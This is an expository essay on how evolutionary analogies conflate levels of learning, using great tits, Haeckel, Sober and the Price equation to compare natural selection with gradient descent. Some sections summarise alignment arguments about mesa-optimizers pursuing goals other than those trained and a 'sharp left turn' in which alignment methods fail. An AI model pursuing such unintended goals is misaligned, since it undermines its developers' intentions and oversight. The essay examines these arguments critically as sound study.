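# Levels of optimisation in evolutionary analogies for AI training

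## What learns in evolution, and what learns when an AI is trained?

An evolutionary analogy uses biological evolution to draw conclusions about AI training or AI systems. These analogies are common in writing on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Evolution*, a wiki entry on AI risk, gives the usual reason, which is that the evolution of humans and their near relatives is the only known case of a fully general, human-level intelligence arising.

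"Evolution" covers several processes that happen at once, each of which can look like learning. An animal learns during its lifetime. A population changes because some members leave more offspring than others. A lineage, meaning a line of ancestors and descendants, accumulates inherited changes over thousands of generations. In some species, animals also copy one another, so knowledge remains after the animal that first had it dies. Here, a "level" means the thing that changes in a learning process, which can be an individual, a population, a lineage or a culture. Conflating levels means treating a finding about one level as a finding about another without showing that the same causes operate there.

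### Milk bottles

In 1921, at Swaythling near Southampton, birds prised the waxboard tops off milk bottles on doorsteps and drank the milk. This is the earliest case in the British Trust for Ornithology's *Tits and Milk Bottles Enquiry 1939-1946*, a survey of a habit that spread over much of Britain. Most of the birds that opened bottles were blue tits and great tits, two small garden species.

Lifetime learning is change in one animal's brain through experience between birth and death. For example, a blue tit pecks through a bottle top and finds cream underneath. The next morning it goes to the bottle sooner and pecks in the right place. Some pecks bring cream and others bring nothing, and these results correct the bird's brain. The bird keeps the skill only while it lives and remembers, and it can't pass the skill on through its eggs, which carry its genes but not what it has learned.

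Birds can also learn by cultural transmission, the passing of knowledge or behaviour between individuals by means other than genes. The survey's organisers thought this explained most of what they saw, with a few birds starting to open milk bottles and the great majority learning it from others in some way. But 89 of their records came from places more than about 25 km from any earlier one, so birds had probably invented the trick many times. *Milk bottle-raiding birds pass on thieving ways to their flock*, in The Conversation, recounts a finding from the 1980s that cast doubt on the copying. Canadian researchers found that chickadees, the North American cousins of tits, soon pierced foil unaided, and that watching an experienced bird did not speed them up. *Milk bottles revisited* (Aplin, Sheldon and Morand-Ferron, 2013) later found strong evidence that blue tits can learn new foraging techniques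 from one another.

The best field evidence comes from great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford. Aplin, Farine and colleagues, in *Experimentally induced innovations lead to persistent culture via conformity in wild birds*, caught two males from each of eight groups. In five groups they taught both males to open a box of mealworms by sliding a door, to the left in some groups and to the right in others. The males from the other three groups got no training. They then released all the birds and put out boxes that opened either way. Over 20 days of access, an average of 75% of the birds in the five groups learned to open the box, against 9% to 53% in the three controls. Birds in the five groups mostly slid the door the way their two trained neighbours did, although the other way worked just as well. Of 14 birds that moved to a group with the opposite custom, ten switched.

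Cultural change is a change in how many birds have a skill and which version of it is common. Selection happens through copying, which depends on whom a bird meets and what most of its neighbours do. When a bird dies, the group loses one carrier but keeps the custom. When Aplin and colleagues put boxes back nine months later, only about 40% of the birds had been there the previous winter. Yet in the two trained groups they retested, 29 and 35 birds opened the boxes, still favouring the same direction as before. In the control group, three birds opened them, and all three had done so the year before.

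Customs can die out, though. Wild, Chimento and colleagues report in *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning* (2022) that only about half of great tits survive any given year, and that at one of their sites none of the birds that knew a newer, two-step puzzle turned up again the next winter. Bottle-opening seems to have died out too, as doorstep deliveries declined. The Oxford ornithologist Christopher Perrins told The Independent that such a tradition disappears if the birds do not pass it to the next generation. Birds also don't always pass on a custom whole. Wild and colleagues found that birds learned the separate moves of the two-step puzzle from others, but worked out how to combine them through their own lifetime learning.

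So far no gene has changed. Now suppose that some tits carry gene variants that give them a slightly better bill for piercing foil, and that the extra cream helps more of them survive the winter. They leave more young, and the variants become more common. This selection, through differences in survival and breeding, changes the frequency of gene variants in the population. Offspring inherit copies of their parents' genes but nothing their parents learned, and a bird that dies without young passes on no genes.

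This step is a supposition for milk bottles, but there is evidence of it for bills. Bosse, Spurgin, Laine and colleagues (2017), in *Recent natural selection causes adaptive evolution of an avian polygenic trait*, compared British and Dutch great tits and found genes for bill shape in the parts of the genome where selection had differed between the two populations. British bills are about 0.4 mm longer than those on the European mainland. Birds with one version of a collagen gene tend to have longer bills, fledge more young and visit garden feeders more often. But in *Response to Perrier and Charmantier*, a 2019 reply to critics of the work, Bosse, Spurgin and colleagues declined to name the feeders as the cause.

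The link between a clever habit and a genetic change is even less certain. Selection can change a trait across generations only if differences in the trait are partly heritable. The review *Animal and human innovation* describes work by Quinn and colleagues, who found very little, if any, heritable variation in how well wild great tits solve problems. So if every tit in one wood opens bottles and none in another does, the two populations may still be genetically the same.

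The remaining candidate is the lineage. Selection within a population sorts existing variants, but over many generations changes build on one another, because a variant that has spread to every bird becomes the starting point for later mutations. *Evolutionary signals of selection on cognition from the great tit genome* (Laine, Gossmann and colleagues, 2016) found that genes related to learning and cognition were over-represented in the regions of the great tit's genome that show positive selection. One of them, EGR1, which plays a part in memory, had changed unusually fast. Among the birds compared, this happened only in the great tit's lineage, after it split from the ground tit, its nearest sequenced relative. This selection may have made tits quicker to learn skills such as opening bottles, though it did not put bottle-opening itself into the genome. A lineage keeps inherited changes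 for as long as it has descendants, and a single death has little effect on it.

### The same questions about an AI system

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how it turns an input into an output. Before training begins, engineers write the code and choose the network's size and layout, the training data, the measure of error, and the size of each correction. Together these form a recipe, which is what changes at this stage. The engineers select among recipes by running small trials and comparing the results, and they can keep what they learn from a failed trial after deleting the network it produced.

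Then training changes the weights. The method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. If $w$ stands for the weights and $L(w)$ for the error they produce, each step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ measures how steeply the error would rise if each weight were increased slightly on its own. Subtracting the gradient moves each weight in the direction that would lower the error. The learning rate $\eta$, one of the settings the engineers chose beforehand, controls how far the weights move.

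Pre-training is the first and broadest stage, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Given "the bird pecked at the milk", the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The usual error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next word. If that word was "bottle" and its probability was 0.1, the error is about 2.3; if later corrections raise the probability to 0.2, the error falls to about 1.6. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces answers or actions, a person or a program scores them, and gradient descent shifts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. After both stages, the training text and scored attempts affect the model only through the lasting changes they made to its weights.

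A trained model can still adapt to its input while its weights stay the same, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given three words in an invented code, along with their meanings, may well translate a fourth. The input changes the network's internal activity. The adaptation disappears when the text is removed, unless somebody saves the text and supplies it again or trains a model on it.

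Finally, developers replace one model with another. Developers select by keeping the methods that did well in tests, and customers influence the selection indirectly. A new model may start from the old one's weights, or from random weights and an improved training recipe, and its training data may include text that an old model wrote. A withdrawn model's weights can be stored indefinitely, so retirement need not be equivalent to death.

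### Outer and inner loops

Several of these optimisation processes run inside others. The outer process, or outer loop, adjusts what the inner loop starts from or how it learns. Engineers who tune the learning rate run an outer loop around gradient descent. Gradient descent is itself the outer loop around any adapting the trained model does in use. In biology, selection on genes is the outer loop around each animal's learning, since it shapes the brain the animal starts with.

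The best-known vocabulary for this in alignment theory comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call the training process the base optimizer. If the trained network itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by some internal criterion, it is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that they gloss as "below". (A meta-optimizer sits above the base optimizer and tunes it.) The definition depends on the network's internal process. A bottle cap keeps water in very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its human designer did the searching. Likewise, a model that adapts to its input is not necessarily a mesa-optimizer, since it might adapt without any such search.

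Why would an outer loop produce an inner one at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates still in the running. The outer process has $P$ bits to spend, and the world contains $N$ situations that each call for different behaviour. Building an inner process that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself costs $f(x)$. Each situation then receives

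$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The outer process has to spread its remaining effort over all $N$ situations, whereas the inner one applies all its effort to the situation at hand. Using invented numbers, if $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 20x$, the sum for ten situations is $100 - x$, so any inner search lowers it. For a hundred situations the sum is $10 + 0.8x$, so more inner search is better until $f(x)$ uses up all of $P$. The paper that introduced the model describes it as making "many questionable simplifying assumptions", but uses it to explain why plants rely on simple built-in responses while animals with nervous systems work out what to do as situations arise.

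### Two arguments from evolution

Hubinger and colleagues write that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. That makes evolution a base optimizer, and human brains are mesa-optimizers that it produced. Yet most people do not care how common their gene variants are, and some decide to have no children. The fear is that AI training could likewise produce a system that pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded, which is inner misalignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls inclusive reproductive fitness an "outer loss function". *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, a post critical of the analogy, quotes a passage in which he writes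 that humans did not break with this function as soon as they took up farming. On the usual account, the break came late, with contraception. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues claim less for the comparison, calling it "an evocative analogy" and to some extent a proof that such a thing can happen, but warning that it will not survive intense scrutiny.

The argument about sudden capability comes mainly from Nate Soares, of the same institute. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) expects that at some point an AI will begin to generalise far beyond its training and master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He argues that it will not need training in each feat, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection among rocket engineers. His evidence is that natural selection ran continuously, yet the curves of what living things could do were "sharply kinked"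 when it produced humans, who with machines far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo. He calls the expected change in AI a sharp left turn, a sudden, broad rise in capability during which methods of alignment stop working. The argument about goals supports the prediction that alignment will fail. Once humans could reason about genetic fitness, they did not start eating and having sex for its sake, and they invented condoms. Pope, who rejects the inference, restates it in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* as the claim that evolution's outer loop built a much faster inner loop in humans, and that gradient descent will do the same in AI.

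Both arguments compare something in biology with something in AI development, but each side of the comparison could refer to more than one level. A person who decides against having children has inherited drives, a lifetime of experience and a culture that makes contraceptives. The moon landing required evolved brains, but also schools and several centuries of physics. Soares mentions the reply that the decisive step was the invention of culture, but does not argue the point. Writers also disagree about whether gradient descent corresponds to evolution or to learning within a single lifetime. For each argument, we therefore need to identify which level its evidence comes from and which level of AI development it applies that evidence to.

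## Why have scholars warned against applying the laws of one level of development to another?

Arguments that apply a law from one level of development to another are much older than AI, and the most famous one failed. In 1866 the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel published *General Morphology of Organisms*, which introduced the words ontogeny, for the development of a single organism, and phylogeny, for the history of its lineage. Haeckel thought that ontogeny briefly repeats phylogeny, with a growing embryo passing through the forms of its ancestors in the order in which they evolved. He later called this the biogenetic law.

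### Embryos and ancestors

The standard example is the row of folds on each side of a human embryo's neck a few weeks after conception. Similar folds in a fish embryo develop into gills. On Haeckel's view, the human embryo is going through its fish stage. This requires new features to appear at the end of development, after everything the ancestors had. The older stages also have to get shorter, or every new species would take longer to grow than the last.

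Haeckel became more willing to call his idea a law over time. Porges, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *From Idea to Law*, counted terms in his books and found that the German for "biogenetic law" does not occur in the 1866 work, but occurs 17 times in the first volume of his 1872 study of chalk sponges and 47 times in an 1874 book on human origins. They also quote his early definitions, in which phylogeny is the history of the "abstract genealogical individual" and ontogeny that of the "concrete morphological individual". This wording describes a lineage as a sort of very large individual. To a reader who accepts it, a parallel between the two histories seems natural even without evidence from embryos.

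Biologists gave up the law because too many embryos did not fit it. Karl Ernst von Baer, an embryologist of the generation before Haeckel, had noticed that embryos resemble the embryos of other species, not the adults. The folds in a human embryo's neck look like those of a fish embryo, but the human embryo never looks like an adult fish. Embryos also have features that no adult ancestor could have had, such as an umbilical cord. Some animals have even dropped the last stage of development instead of adding one. The axolotl, a Mexican salamander, keeps its gills and breeds in water, though its ancestors lost their gills and moved onto land. Genetics later showed that a mutation can alter any stage of development, so biologists no longer had a reason to expect new features to appear at the end.

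Biologists call the axolotl's pattern neoteny, and some of them also applied the idea too broadly. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, describe a version in which humans are "gorillas born too soon", because adult humans look rather like gorilla fetuses. They point out that this can't be a general account of evolution, since adult humans look nothing like the early embryos of fish. Together, recapitulation and neoteny could account for almost any resemblance. If an embryo looked like an adult ancestor, that was recapitulation, and if an adult looked like an ancestor's embryo, that was neoteny. The resemblance alone doesn't show which of the two happened, but a biologist who has worked out the family tree from other evidence can often tell.

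Haeckel was right that embryos carry traces of their ancestry. Porges and colleagues say his influence helped make embryology an indispensable tool for working out which body parts in different animals have a common origin. But the stronger claim, that the sequence of stages in one process dictates the sequence in the other, failed.

### Hall's children and Groos's tiger

The American psychologist G. Stanley Hall applied the law to childhood. He thought that children go on repeating the history of their species after they are born, and that this shows in their play. In the 1920s the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described some of the theory's explanations of children's behaviour in *The Crisis in Psychology*. According to the theory, children are afraid of cats and dogs because these animals were once wild. Water attracts children because their distant ancestors lived in it, and a baby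 waves its arms because those ancestors swam.

Vygotsky accepted some of the facts, such as that children's games have preserved old things like playing with bows. But he objected that Hall read all of a child's behaviour this way, in "the absence of any principle to verify the analogy and to select the facts". For example, Pavel Blonsky, a Russian psychologist who followed Hall, thought that children who climbed trees were repeating the life of early people who lived among rocks and ice, and that children who tore off wallpaper were repeating the stripping of bark from trees. One could instead trace the climbing to apes, and watching children climb would not show which explanation is right.

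Karl Groos, who studied play in animals and people, asked whether Hall's theory could explain why a young tiger plays with its victim, and it can't do so naturally. The cub is practising what it will do as an adult, and Groos thought that a child who pretends to be grown up is doing the same. Groos also compared things of the same kind, the play of one young mammal with the play of another, whereas Hall compared a child's splashing with an amphibian's entire way of life.

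Vygotsky also argued from the tiger example that the history of the species affects the cub's play, because that history has determined what an adult tiger must be able to do, and play prepares the cub for it. This causal connection between the two levels gives no reason to expect the cub's life to resemble the history of tigers.

Vygotsky also cites an argument from Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who studied animal learning. Consciousness appears very early in a child's life but very late in evolution, while the sexual drive appears late in a child's life but early in evolution. If a child's development replayed evolution, the two should appear in the same order in both.

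The idea survived this criticism in a changed form. Vygotsky describes a later theory, which he associates with Thorndike's school, that the individual and the species follow the same laws of development because usefulness governs both. The two histories would then match only in places, because what is useful to a species at an early stage may not be useful to a young child. Vygotsky did not endorse this theory, and he thought psychologists were still far from having examined the question properly. The theory improves on Hall's account by offering a cause. But because it allows for both matches and mismatches, it can explain any result after the fact, so testing it requires someone to predict which features will match.

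### Wiener's two kinds of learning

The comparison between individual and species returned a generation later, this time with machines included. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, wrote that "the race learns even as the individual does", and called Darwinian natural selection a kind of racial learning. He defined a learning system as one that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule, and adjusts that rule to do better by some standard of good performance.

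His main example is a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Such a program scores each legal move by adding up weighted factors, such as how many pieces it has, how freely they can move and how much of the board it controls. The weights might be in the ratio 9:4:4 or 10:3:2, and the program reviews finished games to find which weights go with winning. After a day or so, the program beat Samuel fairly consistently, although he was no expert and later learned to beat it again.

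The terms for the two levels come from a chapter that Wiener added to *Cybernetics* (1961). He used "ontogenetic learning" for learning within a lifetime and "phylogenetic learning" for natural selection among inherited ways of behaving. He thought of both as ways for an animal to adjust to its environment, but took the comparison little further. He did not derive a law of learning from one and apply it to the other.

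He was more interested in how one kind of learning produces the other. He wrote that a large part of the phylogenetic learning of humans had gone into making good ontogenetic learning possible. In other words, selection acted as an outer loop that produced an inner loop of individual learning. He contrasted humans with birds, which he believed, following the biologist Julian Huxley, have little capacity for individual learning and fly, court and build nests correctly the first time. The great tits of Wytham Woods suggest that he overstated this.

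Wiener hedged only a little when he compared the individual and the species, with phrases like "a kind of" learning, but he attached warnings to other comparisons. When he likened a machine copying itself to a gene copying itself, he allowed that the details were different, and added in *God and Golem* that it is as dangerous to reject an analogy without proof as to assert one on thin evidence. He was much more careful about society. The data of economics change their meaning with every new invention, so he wanted cybernetic ideas tested in engineering and biology before anyone applied them to "so formless a field".

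He should have made that comparison more carefully. When Samuel's program loses a game, the loss can change the program's own weights. When a hawk catches a slow tit, neither that tit nor the others become any faster. The next generation may be faster on average because the slow tit left no young.

### Changing the members or changing the mix

Levins and Lewontin describe this difference as one between transformational and variational processes. In a transformational process, a group changes because each of its members changes. Their example is the stars, which evolve as a group because each one passes from the main sequence (the long stage in which it burns hydrogen) to red giant to white dwarf. Lamarck's theory of evolution was also transformational, with every giraffe stretching its neck and passing the result on. Darwin instead proposed a variational process, in which members differ from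 the start and the group changes because some types persist and others disappear, even if no individual member changes.

The two kinds of process support different laws. If every member goes through a series of stages, each of which prepares the next, the order of stages is fixed, no member can skip one, and development can stop partway. Levins and Lewontin see this pattern in Freud's and Piaget's theories of mental development and in Marx's theory of history. Sorting among variants gives no reason to expect any of these features. When large beaks replace small ones in a population, the population hasn't thereby reached a stage that leads to another, and a dry decade may reverse the change.

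In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober used a classroom to illustrate the difference between changing individuals and selecting them. Every child in the room reads at third-grade level. This could be because each child was taught to, or because the school admits only children who already read at that level.

Suppose a class has thirty children, all reading at third-grade level. In one case, they all arrived reading at first-grade level, and two years of lessons brought each of them up to third. In the other, ninety children applied, thirty at each of the first three grade levels, and the school took the top thirty. The average reading level is then 2 among the applicants and 3 in the class, but no child reads any better than before. A visitor who tests the class today would get the same scores in both cases.

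The two classes differ in what happens to a new student. A child who reads at a first-grade level will probably catch up in the taught class if she gets the same lessons. If she is placed in the selected class by mistake, the admissions test will not teach her to read. A parent who picks a school for its results, when those results come from its entrance exam, has mistaken the effect of selection for the effect of teaching.

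The cases also differ in what they explain about a single child. Lessons explain why this girl reads at third-grade level. The entrance exam explains why everyone in the room does, but she must have learned to read somewhere else, perhaps at home. Sober concluded that natural selection works like the exam. In *What selection can and cannot explain*, Helgeson (2013) states the thesis that selection can't explain why an individual has the traits it does, as opposed to that same individual having different ones.

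Not everyone agrees with Sober. Over many generations, selection determines which variants later mutations build on, so a living tit's long bill seems to be partly due to the selection of its ancestors. Sober's defenders can answer that without that selection, different birds would have existed, not this bird with a shorter bill. Helgeson thinks that one well-known critic, the philosopher Bence Nanay, fails to address Sober's position. The dispute is largely over the words "very same individual", and we can explain why today's tits have long bills without settling it. Either way, selection of a bird's ancestors is a different sort of cause from anything the bird has learned.

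Gradient descent repeatedly changes one set of weights, much as lessons change a student, whereas training ten networks and keeping the best one is like admitting students by an entrance exam. AI laboratories do both, so "training selected for this behaviour" could describe either process, and what we can conclude about a particular network depends on which one it was.

Both kinds of change can also happen together. In the Wytham experiment, most birds that moved between groups took up the local custom, so those members changed. Birds also died and others joined, so the mix of members changed too. The statement "the group's custom persisted" is true but doesn't specify which kind of change was responsible.

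Levins and Lewontin deny that an organism simply unfolds from its genes. Normal fruit flies have about 1,100 cells in each compound eye if they develop at 15°C, but only about 750 at 30°C. Among flies taken from a natural population, one genetic type had the third-highest survival of those tested at 14°C and the lowest at 26°C. The spread of a gene variant is therefore a fact about a population in the environment where the sorting took place, and it doesn't follow that the variant would make an individual better off under other conditions.

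### The case for a common law

Levins and Lewontin say that, as far as anyone knows, the evolution of living things is the only historical process that works by sorting variants. Other scholars have thought such processes are everywhere. If those scholars are right, the warnings are weaker, because a law of selection could hold at several levels for the same reason.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued from 1960 onwards that all gains in knowledge come from producing variants without knowing which will work and keeping the ones that do. He arranged these processes in a nested hierarchy. An animal without eyes finds a wall by bumping into it, while one with eyes can see the wall, and can rely on its eyes because natural selection kept those that gave good warning of obstacles. Thinking replaces some of the looking, since a person can try out a route in imagination. Science is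 a further level, in which many people test one another's guesses.

One objection is that animals often don't try things blindly. A tit that found cream yesterday goes straight back to the bottle top. Campbell answered that such foresight comes from earlier trial and selection, by that bird or its ancestors. I think this is a better argument for likeness between levels than Haeckel's, because it explains how one level came to resemble another.

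 It still leaves open how far the resemblance goes, because a process that selection has built needn't work the way selection does.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner made a similar claim in "Selection by Consequences" (1981). He described three kinds of selection: natural selection among organisms, the strengthening of behaviour by reward within a lifetime, and the evolution of cultures. In the second kind, for example, a rat that gets food by pressing a lever presses it more often. Skinner held that in all three, the consequences of past variants explain which ones are common now, without anyone needing to have planned the result.

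That much may well be true at all three levels, but more specific laws don't follow from it. A well-established finding in animal learning is that a rat fed for only some of its lever presses usually keeps pressing for longer after the food stops than a rat fed for every press. A common explanation is that the first rat takes longer to notice the change. The simplest models of natural selection don't predict a similar effect, in which a trait that was useful only in some generations would last longer once it became useless. In those models, how common a gene variant is in the next generation depends, apart from chance, on how common it is now and how well its carriers do now, not on how irregular its past usefulness was.

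In 2001, the philosopher of biology David Hull, the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behaviour analyst Sigrid Glenn made the most careful attempt at a common account of selection. They defined it as repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with an environment, in which how well a variant fares in its environment affects how much it gets copied. They then compared biological evolution, the immune system and learning by reward.

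In the immune system, for example, white blood cells that happen to bind to an invading microbe multiply, their antibody genes mutate as they multiply, and the cells that bind best multiply most. This change is variational among the cells, but it transforms the person, who becomes immune. A scholar therefore has to say what the members are before asking whether a change is transformational or variational. Lifetime learning could likewise turn out to involve sorting among smaller parts of the brain.

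Learning by reward is harder to describe as copying. Critics asked what gets copied when a rat presses a lever for the second time. A daughter cell comes from its mother cell, but the second press comes from a rat whose nervous system has been changed by the first press and its reward. Broadening "copying" to include this makes the account more general but less informative about each case. Hull, Langman and Glenn themselves acknowledged how hard it is to cover all three processes without making the definition empty.

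Biologists have also extended selection to higher levels. *Darwinism and the expansion of evolutionary theory* discusses selection acting on local breeding groups and on whole species. Such an expanded theory would keep the central feature of Darwin's vision "in abstract form", with selection giving evolution its direction at each level. Many levels can share an abstract principle in this way but differ in the details. Mathematical proofs that selection and learning are alike have the same limit, since they cover only what their equations contain.

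### When a law can be carried across

None of these scholars drew up a set of rules, but their arguments imply some conditions for applying a law from one level to another:

1. Say what changes at each level, and whether the members themselves change or only their proportions. For the immune system this means saying whether the members are people or cells.
2. Identify what makes the law hold at the first level, and find separate evidence that the same cause operates at the second. Haeckel's law needed new features to appear at the end of development, and often they don't.
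3. Decide in advance which facts the law should explain and which would count against it. Hall could have asked what children would do if they were not repeating the past.
4. If one process produced the other, follow that connection and don't assume that the product resembles its source. Natural selection shaped the tiger cub's play, but the play isn't a small version of natural selection.
5. Carry over only what depends on the features that both levels have. Rewarded behaviour and useful gene variants both tend to become more common, but this says nothing about how quickly either will disappear when the benefit stops.
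6. Try the law first where the measurements keep the same meaning from one case to the next, as Wiener advised for ideas on their way from engineering to economics.

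## Do natural selection and gradient descent obey the same mathematical law?

Campbell, Skinner and Hull compared selection and learning in prose, and others have since compared them in equations. A single equation describes both a step of natural selection and a step of gradient descent. In both, the change equals a slope multiplied by a second quantity. The two processes differ in what that quantity is and where it comes from.

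### The Price equation

George Price, an American who taught himself population genetics in London, published the equation in 1970. It gives the change in the average of a trait from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the value of the trait in one member of the population, and the bar marks an average. The letter $w$ now stands for relative fitness, not a network's weights. Relative fitness is the number of offspring a member leaves divided by the average number.

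The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta)$, is the part of the change due to selection. It is positive if members with high values of the trait leave more offspring, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the trait and the number of offspring are uncorrelated. The term $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$ is the part due to differences between parents and their offspring, averaged so that parents with more offspring count for more. Levins and Lewontin's variational change belongs in the covariance, and changes in the members themselves belong in the other term.

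Take 300 great tits, and suppose for simplicity that each young bird has one parent and inherits its bill exactly. A hundred of the birds have bills of a standard length, which we can score as 0. Another hundred have bills one unit longer, and the last hundred have bills two units longer, so the average score is 1. The three groups leave 80, 100 and 120 young, which gives them relative fitnesses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The average score among the young is

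$$\frac{(0 \times 80) + (1 \times 100) + (2 \times 120)}{300} = 1.133$$

Selection has raised the average bill length by 0.133 units. If the young of the longest-billed birds have bills half a unit shorter than their parents', selection still contributes 0.133, but the shorter bills of these 120 young, out of 300, contribute −0.2. The average bill length therefore falls by 0.067 units, even though birds with longer bills leave more young.

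Price's equation is a rearrangement of the definition of a change in an average, so it holds for any collection of things, even things that neither breed nor learn. If waves carry the smaller pebbles off a beach, the average pebble size rises by the covariance between size and $w$, which now indicates whether each pebble stayed.

### One step of each

A covariance equals a slope times a variance. Among the 300 tits, fitness rises by 0.2 for each extra unit of bill. The variance of the bills, which is their average squared distance from the mean, is 0.667. Multiplying the slope by the variance gives 0.133 again.

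Suppose a network has a single weight, currently set to 1, and its performance rises by 0.2 for each unit added to that weight. With a learning rate of 0.667, one step of gradient descent also moves the weight by 0.133, to 1.133. (The training formula subtracts the slope because it uses error, but this example uses performance, so the step adds it.) The predicted gain is also the same, since a slope of 0.2 over a distance of 0.133 gives about 0.027 for both the network's performance and the tits' average fitness.

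But the tits' average bill length changed because the mix of birds changed, without any bird's bill changing length, whereas the gradient descent step changed the network's weight itself.

Selection has also reduced the variance, which multiplies the slope, from 0.667 to about 0.649 among the young tits, because birds at the low end have become rarer. If the three types go on leaving young in the same proportions, the next generation moves the average by only 0.126. The learning rate stays at 0.667 until an engineer or a schedule changes it, so if the slope stays the same, the next gradient step covers 0.133 again. After eight steps of this size, the weight is above 2. The average bill length can approach 2 but can't pass it without mutation or some other source of new variation, because no bird has a bill longer than 2.

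The mean and variance also aren't enough to predict what selection will do after the first step. Suppose another flock has the same mean of 1 and the same variance of 0.667, but four-fifths of the birds score about 0.59 and the rest about 2.63. If the slope is 0.2, selection moves the average by 0.133, as before. But this time the variance rises to about 0.81, because the rare high scorers have become more common, so the next step is longer than the first. The two flocks therefore diverge after the first step, even though both follow the same equation.

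### Force, metric and bias

Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, has extended this comparison to most of the algorithms used in machine learning. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change in any set of traits or parameters as

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

The force $\mathbf{f}$ is usually the slope of performance, or of fitness in biology. The metric $\mathbf{M}$ determines how far a given force moves each parameter, and whether a force on one parameter also moves others. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ covers changes that don't come from the current force, such as momentum from earlier steps. The last term, $\boldsymbol{\xi}$, is random noise.

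When there is more than one trait, the metric can cause selection on one trait to change another. Suppose that tits with long bills also tend to have long toes, with a covariance of 0.3 between the two, and that toe length makes no difference to survival, so its slope is zero. If the slope for bills is 0.2, selection still lengthens the average toe by $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ units. In plain gradient descent, the metric is just the learning rate applied separately to each weight, so a weight with a slope of zero doesn't change.

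This contrast depends on whether $\theta$ stands for a network's weights or its behaviours, though. If it stands for behaviours, gradient descent, like natural selection, can alter one while correcting another, because many behaviours rely on the same weights.

Other training methods differ mainly in the metric and the bias. Newton's method, a technique for finding the top or bottom of a curve, takes its metric from the curvature, so its steps are longer where the surface is straight and shorter where it bends sharply. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, keeps a running record of past slopes. It uses this record to give each weight its own step size, which is a metric, and to add momentum, which is a bias.

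In natural selection, the metric is whatever variation the population contains, whereas an engineer can choose the metric. Frank gives the example of CMA-ES, an algorithm modelled on evolution that tests a range of candidate solutions and keeps the range wide enough to go on searching. Strong natural selection, by contrast, tends to use up the variation it depends on, and mutation may take a long time to restore it.

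Frank describes the law's starting point as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts" and states that the law is not an empirical hypothesis. In the purely descriptive version, fitness is defined as each type's new frequency divided by its old one, so no observation could contradict the law. A biologist can still assign a change to the wrong term, for example by mistaking the effect of a change in diet for an inherited difference.

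### When learning happens inside selection

Frank also applies the law to learning that takes place inside a larger process. In the non-heritable case, a bird hatches with parameters $\theta$, and learning shifts them by $\Delta_\tau\theta$ during its life. Its fitness depends on the sum, $\theta + \Delta_\tau\theta$, but it passes on only $\theta$ to its offspring. The outer loop of selection therefore acts on the results of the inner loop of learning, even though offspring don't inherit them.

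Some AI training works this way. Model-agnostic meta-learning searches for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent. After each trial, it discards the weights the network learned and keeps only a correction to the starting weights, calculated from how well the network performed after learning.

In the heritable case, the next round starts from what was learned in the last one. For example, engineers may train several networks in parallel and occasionally replace a weak one with a copy of a strong one, including its learned weights. In another such method, a slowly updated network receives the learned weights of a faster-updating one. Frank compares this method to cultural inheritance or to Lamarck's inheritance of acquired traits.

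The same law applies whether or not learning is inherited, but the results tend to differ. Frank argues that parameters evolve to encode better learning when learning isn't inherited, and a better direct response to the particular challenge when it is. Knowing only that a system obeys the law is therefore not enough to predict which result to expect.

Price's equation can be applied to groups and then again to the members of each group, which makes it useful for separating levels of selection. Suppose there are two flocks of 100 tits. Some birds give alarm calls when they see a hawk, which helps the flock but exposes the caller. Eighty birds call in the first flock and 20 in the second. In the first flock, callers leave an average of 1.1 young each and silent birds 1.3. In the second, which has fewer warnings, callers leave 0.7 and silent birds 0.9.

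Callers fall from 80% to about 77% of the first flock and from 20% to about 16% of the second. But across both flocks they rise from 50% to 51%, because the flock with more callers grows while the other shrinks. Selection between the flocks raises the callers' share by 4.2 percentage points, and selection within them lowers it by 3.2. A biologist who looked only at the overall rise of 1 percentage point would miss that calling is a disadvantage within each flock.

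Nakashima and Kobayashi (2021), in *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, separate selection from learning in a similar way. In their model, agents inherit probabilities and use them to choose a type at random in each generation. They call random mutation of those probabilities "zero-th order", and it brings no gain on average. A first-order rule shifts the probabilities in the direction that raises fitness.

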